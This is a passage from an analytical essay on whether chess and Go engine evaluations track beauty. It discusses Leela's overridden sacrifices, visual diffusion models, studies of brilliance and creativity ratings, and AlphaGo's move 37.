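In 63.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still leads after the last attention step. The change then comes in the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately. Sandmann and colleagues attribute the override mainly to learned priors for safe play, general tendencies that the network acquired in training. To measure them, they calculated how much each layer's policy would be expected to change a concept such as king safety:

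Δ*c* = Σ *p*(*m*) Δ*c*(*m*)

Here *p*(*m*) is the probability of move *m*, and Δ*c*(*m*) is the resulting change in one of Stockfish 8's evaluation terms. If a move with probability 0.75 improves king safety by 20 centipawns and a move with probability 0.25 worsens it by 40, the expected change is 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 40 = 5 centipawns. Early and middle layers put more weight on threats against the opponent, while later layers put more on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

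To test whether this preference causes the override, the researchers shifted the activations at layer 13 so that the policy put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share it solved rose from 88.6 to about 92.4 percent. It solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and missed 129 it had previously solved. Shifts in random directions helped much less.

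This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the override, but besides restoring forgotten solutions, the shift also solved 34.4 percent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles often reward aggression, so part of the gain may come from more aggressive play in general. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether their safety concepts merely identified captures, checks and sacrifices. The concepts correlated with these moves, but the one for the opponent's threats worked considerably better than that correlation would predict.

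When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, it gave an average of 93.1 percent of its visits to the correct move, so the training procedure did not itself favor the safe moves. These exact positions probably never occurred in training, and the network seems to have applied a preference for safe moves that works well in ordinary games. A fairly small search usually corrects the mistake.

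| Search limit (positions) | Forgotten puzzles in which the engine plays the correct first move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 8 | 53.7% |
| 32 | 78.3% |
| 128 | 92.0% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% |

The engine played nearly all these sacrifices, although its network preferred other moves. That preference can't be seen from the engine's moves alone, but judging by the network's final policy alone, one would wrongly conclude that it had missed the idea entirely.

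### Finding sacrifices from pictures of the board

In November 2026, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues reported in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* that general image and video models can also learn to find sacrifices without search. They trained an image model and a video model on three million Lichess puzzles. Both are diffusion models, which create pictures by gradually removing noise. Each model receives a picture of the board, without the rules or a list of legal moves, and marks the moving piece's starting square in blue and its destination in red. The video model also draws the expected replies and later positions.

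The test set contained 10,000 puzzles from games that the models had not seen in training, including 1,001 that Lichess labels as sacrifices. The score counts only the first move.

| Method | All puzzles | Sacrifices |
|---|---|---|
| Random legal move | 5.5% | 3.8% |
| Copy the answer from the most similar training position | 18.6% | 16.4% |
| Image model | 56.0% | 46.3% |
| Video model | 56.4% | 47.9% |
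| Video model, most common answer from several attempts | 65.4% | 57.3% |

In one puzzle, White can win an undefended rook immediately. Both models instead offer the queen with check on f7, and Black's king moves into the corner. They then offer the queen again on f8, where Black's rook has to take it, and White's rook recaptures with checkmate. The image model makes each choice from a new picture of the current position and never draws the continuation.

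Further tests by Razlighi and colleagues confirm that copying similar positions cannot explain these results. In one position, the image model plays a rook sacrifice that forces checkmate in three. Adding a white bishop on c3 makes an immediate queen checkmate possible, and the model switches to it. Over many such changes, the model found the new best move 39.5 percent of the time, compared with 6.7 percent for copying. But the model kept its old move in 35.3 percent of the cases where that move was no longer best, so it often missed the significance of a single piece.

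Video models also choose the first move better when they are trained to draw the whole solution. With 400,000 training puzzles, a model trained this way found 24.6 percent of first moves, compared with 21.4 percent for one trained only on the first move. The gain is modest, but it fits the idea that a network can learn from a move's later consequences without searching through them when it plays.

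All the training positions were puzzles, in which the player to move always has a good move. Training on puzzles therefore encourages sacrifices more than training on ordinary games, where many sacrifices simply lose a piece. Leela's tendency to play safe moves and the visual models' tendency to sacrifice may both be reasonable given their training data, in which case neither would be evidence of taste. The visual models also have no separate value output, so their success shows that a network can select a surprising move without evaluating the position.

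### Blocked chess positions and rings in Go

A strong evaluation can still make systematic errors, and these errors give clues to what it measures. Chess engines long overrated blocked positions, where locked pawns leave neither side a way through. If White has an extra rook but no open line to use it on, Shannon's formula still counts five points for the rook. Search may not help, because White still has the rook at the end of every line examined. A player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, but that may be a hundred turns away, far beyond the depth of an ordinary search. A person can often see much sooner that neither side will make progress.

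A learned value function can make the same mistake for a different reason. It learns the average result of positions that it treats as similar, and an extra rook usually wins. If the network doesn't distinguish blocked positions from open ones, the many wins will outweigh the few draws. It then gives the blocked position a high evaluation because it resembles winning positions, even though White has no winning plan.

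Go networks have a comparable weakness with groups of stones arranged in a ring. A group is safe if it surrounds two separate empty areas, called eyes, because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it. In *The weakness of AI Go programs*, Cohen describes a game in which a black group encircles a white one, with more white stones outside the ring. Each group has only one eye and little chance of making another. The position looks good for the program, which plays elsewhere until it loses the ring and a large part of the board.

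Cohen attributes the failure to the separation between the network's evaluation and the program's search. A person can count the moves each side needs to capture the other's group, then revise their overall judgement of the position. According to Cohen, Go programs have no direct way to do this. Their search tries moves in many orders, although often only the total number matters. For example, two local sequences of five moves each can be interleaved in 252 ways without changing the total. If the program mostly searches other parts of the board, it may not detect the danger until the group is lost.

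Cohen calls the weakness very difficult to repair. Cohen adds that developers may adjust the programs until people can no longer exploit it, but that the programs are still far from perfect. The essay is undated, so we can't tell from it whether the strongest Go networks of late 2026 still have the weakness. The example still shows that a program far stronger than any person can misjudge a group that a person can evaluate by counting.

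These errors also matter for comparisons with human taste. Composers of chess studies look for exceptions to the usual rules, such as the draw in Réti's study, where White's king seems hopelessly far away. A value function trained on ordinary games may be least reliable in such positions. If it gives a beautiful study a low value, it may have misjudged the result, and the low value is then weak evidence of how it responds to beauty.

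### What the value output leaves out

The forgotten puzzles are also misjudged positions, and the cause of the misjudgment is easier to trace. Leela's policy and value outputs share the same 15 layers, so Sandmann and colleagues could compare the two. They recorded the value output before and after the solution's first move, both times from the point of view of the player making that move.

| Puzzles | Win, draw and loss before the move | Win after the move |
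|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6%, 42.1%, 36.3% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0%, 21.6%, 15.4% | 88.6% |

In the forgotten puzzles, the value output rates a loss as more likely than a win until the player makes the sacrifice. The estimated chance of winning then rises by 54 percentage points on average, and from 1.4 to 99.8 percent in the puzzle with the queen sacrifice.

The low value before the move closely matches the network's own policy. The value of a position under a policy is the average of the values after each possible move, weighted by how likely the policy is to choose it:

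*v*(*s*) = Σ *p*(*m*) *v*(position after *m*)

Sandmann and colleagues did this calculation for the chance of winning. On average, the policy gives the correct move in a forgotten puzzle a probability of 16.9 percent, and the chance of winning after that move is about 75.7 percent. The correct move therefore contributes 0.169 × 0.757, or 12.8 percentage points, and all the other moves contribute about 10 points. The total is 23.0 percent, close to the 21.6 percent that the value output gives directly. The Saavedra study had a low value for the same reason when its imagined players rarely promoted to a rook. But Leela's estimate is probably also too low as a forecast of its training games, because the search used in those games would normally find the sacrifice.

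The rise in value after the move is a rough measure of how unexpected the move was, given the network's earlier evaluation. Some programs that score beauty make a similar comparison between shallow and deep searches. But the rise appears only when someone compares two evaluations. The value output could be the same for a forgotten puzzle as for an ordinary bad position with no hidden resource. A dull move that the network had undervalued could also produce a large rise. A perfect evaluation would show no rise even after an astonishing sacrifice, because the best move never changes the game-theoretic value.

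Before the move, the network's activations carry information about the later moves that justify the sacrifice. Its inner layers often favour the sacrifice, while its final policy favours something safer. A person who noticed the same conflict might well call the move surprising. The experiments show that a network can contain the information that makes a move surprising while its value output gives only a poor chance of winning, but none shows that the network represents the conflict as surprise, let alone enjoys it.

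## Whether a high evaluation is a sign of beauty

Leela's network wrongly gave the forgotten puzzles low values, so those values are poor evidence about beauty. But even a perfectly accurate value function would give the same number to positions that people admire and positions that bore them. High values and beauty might still tend to occur together, but testing this requires data from human players.

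### The equal-value argument

The argument against treating an engine's evaluation as a measure of beauty has three premises:

1. Some positions have the same value but differ greatly in beauty.
2. If a function gives two positions the same output, nobody can tell them apart from that output alone.
3. A measure of beauty must give different results for positions that differ greatly in beauty.

It follows that the value is not a measure of beauty.

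Positions with the same value can differ in beauty. Réti's study is a draw, but so is almost any quiet ending in which each side has only a king and a rook. The same is true of wins. *A Behavioral and Biological Analysis of Aesthetics* describes the end of the "immortal game" of 1851, in which Adolf Anderssen made a long series of sacrifices and then gave checkmate with two knights and a bishop while his opponent still had all his pieces (not counting pawns). The game became famous, but its final position is worth +1, the same as when a player with two queens chases a lone king to the edge of the board and gives checkmate.

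The second premise is a matter of logic. If some rule *h* gave a beauty score *B* from the value *v*, so that *B*(*s*) = *h*(*v*(*s*)) for every position *s*, then two positions with the same *v* would have the same *B*. Changing the scale or setting a threshold for "beautiful" would not distinguish them.

The third premise comes from what it means to measure something. A thermometer that gave the same reading in ice and in boiling water would not be measuring temperature.

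Because a network's outputs almost never match exactly, a rule could in principle use them to separate beautiful drawn positions from plain ones. It might call a position evaluated at 0.0127 beautiful and one at 0.0131 plain. But the rule would have to switch back and forth over such tiny differences, which would change whenever developers retrained the network. Leela's separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss are more useful because they distinguish a tense position from a dead one, though they can't distinguish a masterpiece from a plain position when both are almost certain draws.

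### How values and beauty could still be correlated

The argument rules out calculating beauty from the value, but the two could still be correlated. In a hypothetical example, players rate eight positions for beauty on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Value | Beauty ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 9, 7, 5, 3 | 6 |
| Draw | 7, 5, 3, 1 | 4 |

Someone who knew nothing about a position would do best to guess the average beauty, 5, with a mean squared error of 6. Someone who knew its value could guess 6 for a win and 4 for a draw, which reduces the error to 5. The value therefore explains one sixth of the variation in beauty, a correlation of about 0.41. The other five sixths is variation among positions with the same value, so no rule based only on the value can predict it.

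A high evaluation could be a sign of beauty without being a measure of it. How good a sign it is depends on which positions and moves people rate, and on whether they admire some of them simply for winning.

### Beauty as a cue to strength

The best reason to expect a correlation between high evaluations and beauty is that strong players may use beauty to find good moves. Rementeria-Sanz (2020), in *El factor estético en la automatización de tareas lógicas*, describes a version of this idea from the grandmaster David Bronstein and his co-author Smolyan, who held that aesthetic feeling guides the intellect in its search for satisfactory combinations. A trained player might notice harmony among the pieces, or a geometrical pattern, and look for a move there before calculating.

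People can judge chess positions quickly. In *Intuition in chess*, Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) briefly showed positions to 63 players, from candidate masters to world-class players, and asked them to evaluate each one. Better players made smaller errors, and skill accounted for 44 percent of the variation in error. A sense of beauty could be part of what guides these quick judgements, but recognising familiar patterns could also explain them without any aesthetic feeling.

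Other evidence fits the idea less well. According to Rementeria-Sanz, Margulies found that weaker players broadly agreed with his thirty experts about which solutions were beautiful. If beauty were mainly a learned cue to strength, one might expect the two groups to disagree more, since they differ so much in how well they judge positions. Avni's observation that competitive players put strong moves before beauty doesn't settle the matter, because a player could do that and still use beauty as a cue without noticing.

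Strength may be a poor cue to beauty even if beautiful moves are almost always strong. Iqbal and Yaacole hold that aesthetic play in chess is effective, but that effective play is not necessarily aesthetic. An invented sample of 1,000 moves shows how large the difference can be.

| | Strong moves | Weak moves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beautiful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Plain | 291 | 699 | 990 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

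Nine in ten of the beautiful moves are strong, so a player who spots one has good reason to examine it. But only 9 of the 300 strong moves, or 3 percent, are beautiful. That is three times the overall rate, so a high evaluation is some evidence of beauty. It is still a poor way to pick out beautiful moves, because most good moves in real games are ordinary ones such as recaptures and sensible retreats.

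Bronstein and Smolyan's idea gives no reason to doubt the equal-value argument, because it describes how people get from beauty to strength. Inferring beauty from an evaluation requires the reverse.

### Information that a single value leaves out

Another reply is that the network's activations might distinguish equally valued positions even though its output can't. Suppose the last layer has two activations, and the network adds them, multiplies the sum by 0.1 and applies tanh. Activations of 3 and 1 give a value of about 0.38, and so do activations of 1 and 3. A probe that subtracts the second activation from the first gives 2 for one position and −2 for the other, a difference that is lost when the network adds the activations.

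This reply is correct, and it limits the conclusion to the output. It doesn't show that any of the differences inside real networks have to do with beauty.

Researchers can also learn more from the value function by applying it to several positions. In Réti's study, only one of White's four legal moves keeps the draw, while in the quiet rook ending most moves do. The two positions have the same value, but the values of the alternative moves distinguish them. Having only one drawing move isn't enough to make a position beautiful, but values from different parts of the game tree contain much more information than the value at its root.

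*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) observes that an engine's evaluation gives its preferred move but not the chess ideas behind that choice. The paper proposes a method for finding reusable concepts and using them to explain moves in ordinary language. It tests how well the concepts separate good positions from bad ones, not whether they match the engine's internal calculations. If the beauty of a move lies in the thought behind it, people who want to predict beauty need a method like this as well as the engine's evaluations.

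### Expert ratings of correctness and originality

Human ratings give a rough idea of how strength relates to the qualities people admire. Scherbakova, Engelhard and Bahar (2025), in *Development and validation of the scale of aesthetics and creativity in chess*, asked 132 players to choose a move in each of three positions. Two grandmasters and a candidate master then rated each distinct solution from 1 to 5 for six qualities. The quality closest to a high evaluation was correctness, which means that the solution works against any defence.

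| Quality | Correlation with correctness | Variation in common |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 0.94 | 88% |
| Use of tactical themes | 0.74 | 55% |
| Originality | 0.47 | 22% |
| Sacrifice | 0.42 | 18% |
| Breaking a rule of thumb | 0.22 | 5% |

The last column is the square of the correlation. Economy correlates so closely with correctness partly because the researchers defined it as the shortest route to an advantage using no more pieces than necessary. A solution that gains no advantage can hardly be economical in this sense.

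Breaking a rule of thumb, the first principle on Margulies's list, had little to do with correctness. In one position, unrated players found striking moves that didn't quite work, and their solutions averaged 4.0 for breaking rules but only 3.1 for correctness. In another, they found sound but conventional moves, which averaged 2.1 for breaking rules and 4.3 for correctness.

The correlations come from only three positions, and Scherbakova and colleagues chose positions that each had a single original and effective solution. That choice probably raised the correlation between correctness and originality, because in most positions the best move isn't original. The raters also knew the intended solutions beforehand. None of the six ratings was for beauty itself. A total score would include correctness, so some correlation with an engine's evaluation would be built in.

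### Brilliant moves on Lichess

In *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024) tested the connection between evaluation and beauty on brilliant moves. They collected 820 moves that Lichess users had marked with two exclamation points in studies, the site's collections of annotated games and positions, and trained classifiers to tell these moves from others.

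The classifiers used the output of two engines, the strong Leela and the weaker Maia, which learned to predict human moves. Besides the engines' estimates of the chance of winning, Zaidi and Guerzhoy used features that describe the shape of the search tree. For example, an engine builds a deep, narrow tree when it follows one promising line a long way, and a wider tree when it finds many reasonable moves. The shape can therefore contain information about a position that the final evaluation leaves out.

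The results are reported as balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of brilliant moves that a classifier labels correctly and the percentage of other moves that it labels correctly. A classifier that called every move brilliant would score 100 percent on the brilliant moves and 0 percent on the others, for a balanced accuracy of 50 percent.

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
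| Strong engine's chance of winning | 61% |
| All features, with the same kind of classifier | 74% |
| Best neural network | 79% |

A high evaluation is therefore a sign of brilliance, but a weak one. The evaluation improved on guessing by 11 percentage points, and the extra features added another 13 with the same kind of classifier. Even the first 11 points could come just from ruling out bad moves, since annotators rarely give two exclamation points to a losing move. To find out whether evaluations separate brilliant moves from ordinary good ones, researchers would have to compare brilliant moves only with other moves that were the best available.

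The most interesting result is that, when the strong engine's rating stays the same, the classifier is more likely to call a move brilliant if the weaker engine rates it lower. Suppose the strong engine gives two moves an 80 percent chance of winning, while the weaker engine gives one of them 75 percent and the other 40. The second move is counter-intuitive because it looks bad to something like an ordinary player but is just as good as the first.

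A simple classifier shows how this works. Let *S* be the strong engine's rating and *W* the weaker engine's, and suppose the log odds of brilliance include the terms *aS* − *bW*, with *a* and *b* both positive. The same expression can be written as

*aS* − *bW* = (*a* − *b*)*S* + *b*(*S* − *W*)

so a negative weight on the weaker engine's rating amounts to a reward for the gap between the two. It matters that *S* stays fixed. Both engines give blunders low ratings, so a low *W* on its own would mostly pick out bad moves.

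This gap is a reasonable measure of Levitt and Friedgood's paradox, and it resembles the rise in Leela's estimate when a player makes the sacrifice in a forgotten puzzle. But it also measures difficulty, so an ugly defensive move that weak players overlook could have the same gap.

The labels are another weakness. Anyone can write a Lichess study, and a user may add two exclamation points because a move decided the game, because it is famous, or because an engine or website had already praised it. A move without them isn't necessarily plain, since the user may not have bothered to mark it.

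The accuracy figures also depend on the proportion of brilliant moves in the sample. With equal numbers of brilliant and other moves, 83 percent of the moves that the best network classified as brilliant had the label, and 75 percent of the rest did not. These figures imply that it identified about 72 percent of the brilliant moves and misclassified about 15 percent of the others as brilliant. If only one move in a hundred were brilliant, the network would find about 72 of the 100 brilliant moves among 10,000, but it would also misclassify nearly 1,500 others, so fewer than one in twenty of the moves it classified as brilliant would have the label.

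### Creativity as newness, value and surprise

Yang and Tuzhilin (2026), in *Towards Defining, Measuring and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications*, studied creative moves instead. They treat creativity as distinct from brilliance, partly because Chess.com requires a good sacrifice for its brilliant label. Following Margaret Boden, who has written widely on creativity and computers, they require a creative thing to be new, valuable and surprising. Their formula multiplies the three:

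*C* = *N*<sup>α</sup> × *V*<sup>β</sup> × *S*<sup>γ</sup>

*N* is newness, *V* is value and *S* is surprise, and the exponents set how much each one counts. If any of the three is zero, creativity is zero too. An earlier formula added them, so a new and surprising but worthless move could get a high score.

Yang and Tuzhilin calculated the scores for chess using 94,565 games, with about 7.7 million moves, from a ChessBase collection. They used the games played before 1960 as the initial record of what was already known, then extended that record year by year.

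- Newness is 1 if the move had never occurred in an earlier game and 0 if it had.
- Value is Stockfish's evaluation after a search to depth 15.
- Surprise is the distance between a numerical description of the move and the average description of the moves that people had previously played in the same position.

The labels came from experts' written comments. About 17,000 comments contained "creative" or a similar word. Three language models then answered questions about each comment, including whether it mentioned or implied creativity and whether it described the move as surprising. Yang and Tuzhilin kept a comment only if all three models gave the same answers and similar justifications. This left 639 moves, 78 percent of them labeled "creative".

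The main measure of the formula's performance was its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen creative move higher than a randomly chosen uncreative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The basic version reached 0.618, with a standard deviation of 0.08 across five test sets, and a more flexible version reached 0.636.

Yang and Tuzhilin call this satisfactory for a hard task and note that a model for predicting medical outcomes scored 0.60. That comparison doesn't help, because the difficulty of predicting medical outcomes has no bearing on chess. They say they found no comparable method for chess, but they could have tested value, newness and surprise separately, much as Zaidi and Guerzhoy tested the chance of winning. Without those results, we can't tell whether value contributes to the prediction.

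The labels are partly circular because Yang and Tuzhilin, when they asked the language models about creativity, defined it as "novelty + value + surprise", the same three components as in the formula. A good score would therefore partly reflect their own definition rather than what players mean by "creative". This makes the modest score more surprising, though the way they measured the components may explain it.

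The labels are also unbalanced. With 78 percent of the moves labelled creative, a program that called every move creative would be right 78 percent of the time, so Yang and Tuzhilin rely on the AUC. Only about 140 of the moves were uncreative, and all of those had attracted comments about creativity. The AUC doesn't correct for this, or for the absence of ordinary moves, which nobody comments on. The test therefore compares moves that experts called creative with moves that experts mentioned in similar terms but didn't praise, and it can't show how well the formula would pick out creative moves from a whole game.

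The correlation between value and surprise was −0.029, or almost zero. Yang and Tuzhilin take this as support for treating the two as separate qualities. It can't show that surprising moves are no stronger than others, because they measured value by Stockfish's number with its usual sign, positive when White is ahead and negative when Black is. Four invented moves show the effect.

| Move | Surprise | Value for White | Value for the player moving |
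|---|---|---|---|
| Strong surprise by White | 1 | +3 | +3 |
| Routine move by White | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong surprise by Black | 1 | −3 | +3 |
| Routine move by Black | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both surprising moves are strong, so surprise has a correlation of 1 with value for the player moving. Its correlation with value for White is 0, because the +3 and −3 cancel. A brilliant move by Black would lower the measured value. The negative numbers also conflict with Yang and Tuzhilin's definition, under which value can't be below zero, and with their method of fitting the formula, which takes the logarithm of each ingredient. Negative numbers and zero have no real logarithm, and Yang and Tuzhilin don't explain in the paper how they dealt with this.

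The value also describes the position rather than what the move contributed to it. A routine move by a player who is already a queen ahead gets a high value. Taking the change in the evaluation would be better, but pawn units would still be misleading. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), which tests chess commentary by language models, uses a formula from Lichess to convert an evaluation of *c* centipawns into a percentage chance of winning. It simplifies to

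100 / (1 + e<sup>−0.00368208*c*</sup>)

An improvement from 0 to 100 centipawns raises the chance of winning from 50 to about 59 percent. An improvement from 900 to 1,000 centipawns is also worth one pawn, but it raises the chance only from about 96.5 to 97.5 percent.

The measure of surprise is also incomplete, because it depends on which moves people had played before in exactly the same position. This works in the opening, where thousands of games repeat the same moves, but few positions from the middle of a game recur. The paper doesn't explain what score a move gets when there is no earlier move to compare it with, and many admired moves come from such positions.

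### The missing comparison with raw evaluations

Both studies used evaluations made after search, so neither tests the value function on its own. If a sacrifice wins by force, Stockfish at depth 15 will often find the win, even when the network's raw evaluation does not reflect it.

A better experiment would record the network's raw probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss before and after each admired move, together with the evaluation after a long search. Researchers would compare each admired move with an equally strong move from a similar position that several players had judged ordinary. They could then give the same kind of classifier the raw evaluations, the searched ones or both, and the difference in accuracy would show how much each contributes.

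Zaidi and Guerzhoy found that, among moves of equal strength, people admired the ones that the weaker engine rated lower. If raw evaluations follow the same pattern, a high first estimate would be a sign that a winning move is obvious, and the moves people find brilliant would more often be ones the network had underrated.

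## Who saw the beauty of AlphaGo's move 37

AlphaGo played move 37 in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol in Seoul, on 10 March 2016. It is the best-known machine move that people call beautiful, and it had a probability of about one in ten thousand under a policy trained on human games. Producing beauty and perceiving it are separate abilities, since frost makes fine patterns on a window without seeing them, and a critic can love a painting without being able to paint. It is far from clear that anything in AlphaGo responded to what the spectators admired in the move.

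### A shoulder hit on the fifth line

AlphaGo played black and Lee played white. Each had placed eighteen stones, and the game was still in its opening. One of Lee's stones was on the right side of the board, on the fourth line from the edge.

Go players count lines inwards from the nearest edge. A stone on the third line is good for securing territory along the edge, while one on the fourth has more influence over the centre. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone, on the side facing the centre, to keep it from expanding inwards. The opponent usually replies by pushing along the edge, and the players then build parallel rows, one enclosing territory at the edge and the other facing the centre.

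After a shoulder hit against a stone on the third line, each push gives the opponent two empty points between the new stone and the edge, compared with three if the stone is on the fourth line. Players generally thought three points per push was too much to give up for a wall whose value in the centre was uncertain. AlphaGo played the shoulder hit against a fourth-line stone anyway, at P10 on the fifth line.

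One Go player discussing the game that day in emeraldemon's forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* expected the professional Takemiya to approve of AlphaGo's move. The player recalled that Takemiya had played even higher, on the sixth line, and let opponents take fourth-line territory while he built a huge centre.

### How AlphaGo chose the move

After the match, Google announced that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 37. Dean's *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026) traces the figure to AlphaGo's imitation policy, which was trained mainly on amateurs' games. The figure therefore estimates how likely such players were to choose the move, not how strong the move was. With 325 points still empty, someone choosing at random would have played move 37, at P10, about 31 times as often as the policy predicted. The policy also gives tiny probabilities to many terrible moves.

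AlphaGo's search took its suggestions from this same policy, so it may seem odd that the search found the move at all. In the version that Silver and colleagues published, each new visit goes to the move with the highest total of

*Q* + 5*P*√*N* / (1 + *n*)

Here *Q* is the move's mean evaluation so far, on a scale from −1 to 1, and *P* is its probability under the policy. *N* is the number of visits to all the moves in the position, and *n* is the number of visits to this one. The second term is a bonus for moves the search has rarely visited. It starts very small for an unlikely move but grows with *N* as long as the search doesn't visit that move.

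In an invented example, a conventional move has a policy probability of 0.5 and has received 36,000 of the first 40,000 visits. An unlikely move has a probability of 0.0001 and no visits.

| Move | Mean evaluation | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.085 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| Unlikely, before any visit | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Unlikely, after one good evaluation | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.200 |
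| Unlikely, after one bad evaluation | −0.100 | 0.050 | −0.050 |

The unlikely move has just overtaken the conventional one, so the search visits it for the first time. The search keeps returning to it only if the evaluation is good. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, so an unlikely move has to keep getting good evaluations to be chosen.

The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said AlphaGo could evaluate 10,000 positions a second. At that speed, 40,000 visits would take about four seconds, and the program often spent more than a minute on a move. So a policy probability of one in ten thousand would have delayed the search but not stopped it.

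The one-in-ten-thousand figure and the general design are documented, and they imply that AlphaGo chose the move because of its evaluations and despite the policy. Why the evaluations were so favourable is conjecture. The value network may have rated the position highly at once, or only after the search had looked several moves further. The version that played Lee may also have used different constants from the published version.

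Fan Hui, a professional who had lost five games to an earlier version of AlphaGo, later said that its decisions were "unencumbered by the tradition" of human play. Google Arts & Culture published the remark with an exhibition about AI. The remark is true of AlphaGo Zero, but the version that played move 37 had a policy learned from human games, which its search had to override to choose that move.

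### From a suspected mistake to "so beautiful"

Lee was smoking on the balcony when AlphaGo played the move. Aja Huang, the DeepMind scientist who placed AlphaGo's stones on the board, put one where nobody expected it, and some witnesses wondered whether he had made a mistake, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on the long game of AI*. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank who was commentating in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, apparently thinking someone had entered the move wrongly. In the forum thread, a player passed on a rumour that Gu Li and other Chinese professionals had laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves, and asked if it was this one. Gu later helped Fan write DeepMind's official commentaries on the match.

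Lee came back, looked amazed, and took more than 12 minutes to reply. Fan, who was also watching, was puzzled at first but came to admire the move. "It's not a human move," he said, and "So beautiful." Quartz printed both remarks that week, but attributed the second to an unnamed grandmaster and applied it to AlphaGo's whole game. Redmond's praise also covered more than one stone. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) quotes him as finding "a great beauty to the opening". This fits Levitt and Friedgood's view that beauty belongs to a move-set, since a shoulder hit has little appeal apart from the stones it works with.

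Hassabis was careful to attribute the word "beautiful" to the commentators. The American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) reported that he was pleased AlphaGo had played "surprising and beautiful moves, according to the commentators". AlphaGo's own assessment was a winning probability, which Hassabis said rose through the second half of the game while the professionals kept changing their minds about who was ahead.

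In his best-known comment, from the 2017 documentary *AlphaGo*, Lee said he had thought the program was based on probability calculation, but this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." Gigaom reports that he also called the move beautiful. Ten years after the match, he told an audience in Seoul that every move in the history of Go had contained a player's personality and emotions. "AI doesn't have that," he added, as quoted in The Korea Herald's *Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it*. His remarks are compatible if a move can be creative without expressing personality or emotion.

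These reactions are hard to interpret because the spectators came to understand the move better while also learning that AlphaGo was winning. Either could explain why they began to see a suspected mistake as a masterpiece.

### Later analysis with stronger programs

KataGo, an open-source program stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016, largely confirms the choice. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have exchanged another pair of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit. Before any search, a recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25 percent, compared with about 1 in 10,000 from the AlphaGo policy trained to predict human moves. By a common measure of surprise, −log<sub>2</sub> *p*, the move had about 13.3 bits of surprise for AlphaGo's policy but only 2 bits for KataGo's. Much of people's astonishment therefore came from how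 people played in 2016.

KataGo's evaluation barely changes when AlphaGo plays move 37 or over the next few moves. Lee's reply was sound, and Black had other moves that were about equally good. This is hard to reconcile with DeepMind's account. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) calls move 37 "decisive" and says the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later. But a stone near the centre has a good chance of becoming useful at some point in a hundred moves, and a value function that averages over many continuations can favour it without a plan for any particular use. Yoo Changhyuk, a professional who commentated in Korean, blamed the defeat on mistakes Lee made much later, in overtime.

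The evidence suggests that move 37 was very good, but neither the only good move nor the one that won the game. It could still be beautiful, just as Kotov's queen sacrifice is still admired although he later missed a prettier finish. But some of the admiration for move 37 rests on the belief that it decided the game, which the evidence only weakly supports.

### Taste, spectators or winning

People who think AlphaGo showed taste in the move can point out that there was little to calculate. No group of stones was about to die, and the consequences would take fifty moves or more to appear. The choice depended on which overall arrangement was better, and professionals often say they make such choices because a move feels right. Fan called it "a moment of inspiration" and credited AlphaGo with a "free spirited" style. Still, a judgement of the whole board need not be aesthetic, since an accurate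 prediction of the winner would have led to the same move.

Others locate the beauty in the human response. The stone at P10 did not change between when experts took it for a mistake and when Fan called it beautiful, so the difference must have been in the people looking at it. Similarly, the endgame database that Nunn explored contained the win before he saw that it was worth showing. This view explains the reception of move 37 well, and it doesn't make the beauty arbitrary, because the spectators were responding to real relations between the stones. It doesn't settle whether the program responded to those relations too.

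Hassabis seems to stand somewhere between these views. He calls Go an "objective" art, in which an original move is creative only if it is also effective, because anyone can be original by playing at random. Move 37 meets that standard. But he also told Fast Company Middle East that it was "not true out-of-the-box creativity", for which an AI would have to invent a game as deep and beautiful as Go. This is a harder test, but it is still a test of what an AI can produce. A program can use the results of games to learn which moves are good, but not which games are worth playing, so to invent games it would need some other standard for telling an elegant game from a dull one.

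*Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives a simpler explanation, which doesn't involve taste. Written after the second game, it discusses AlphaGo's puzzling moves in general and doesn't single out move 37. People could once explain a chess program's moves in psychological terms, such as a fondness for moving its queen. As programs improved, these explanations no longer helped predict the next move. Yudkowsky compares a strong program to a time machine that checks the future and outputs a move that leads to a win. The program doesn't actually work this way, but a person who can't find its mistakes should expect the same moves from it as from the time machine, and can explain a move only by saying that it leads to a win.

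On this view, "AlphaGo has a taste for shoulder hits" would add something only if AlphaGo played them more often than winning requires. Much of the psychological language used about the program can likewise be restated in terms of winning. For example, *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"* (Garlock, 2016) quotes the official commentaries' statement that AlphaGo "prefers White", which presumably means that it gave White the better chance of winning.

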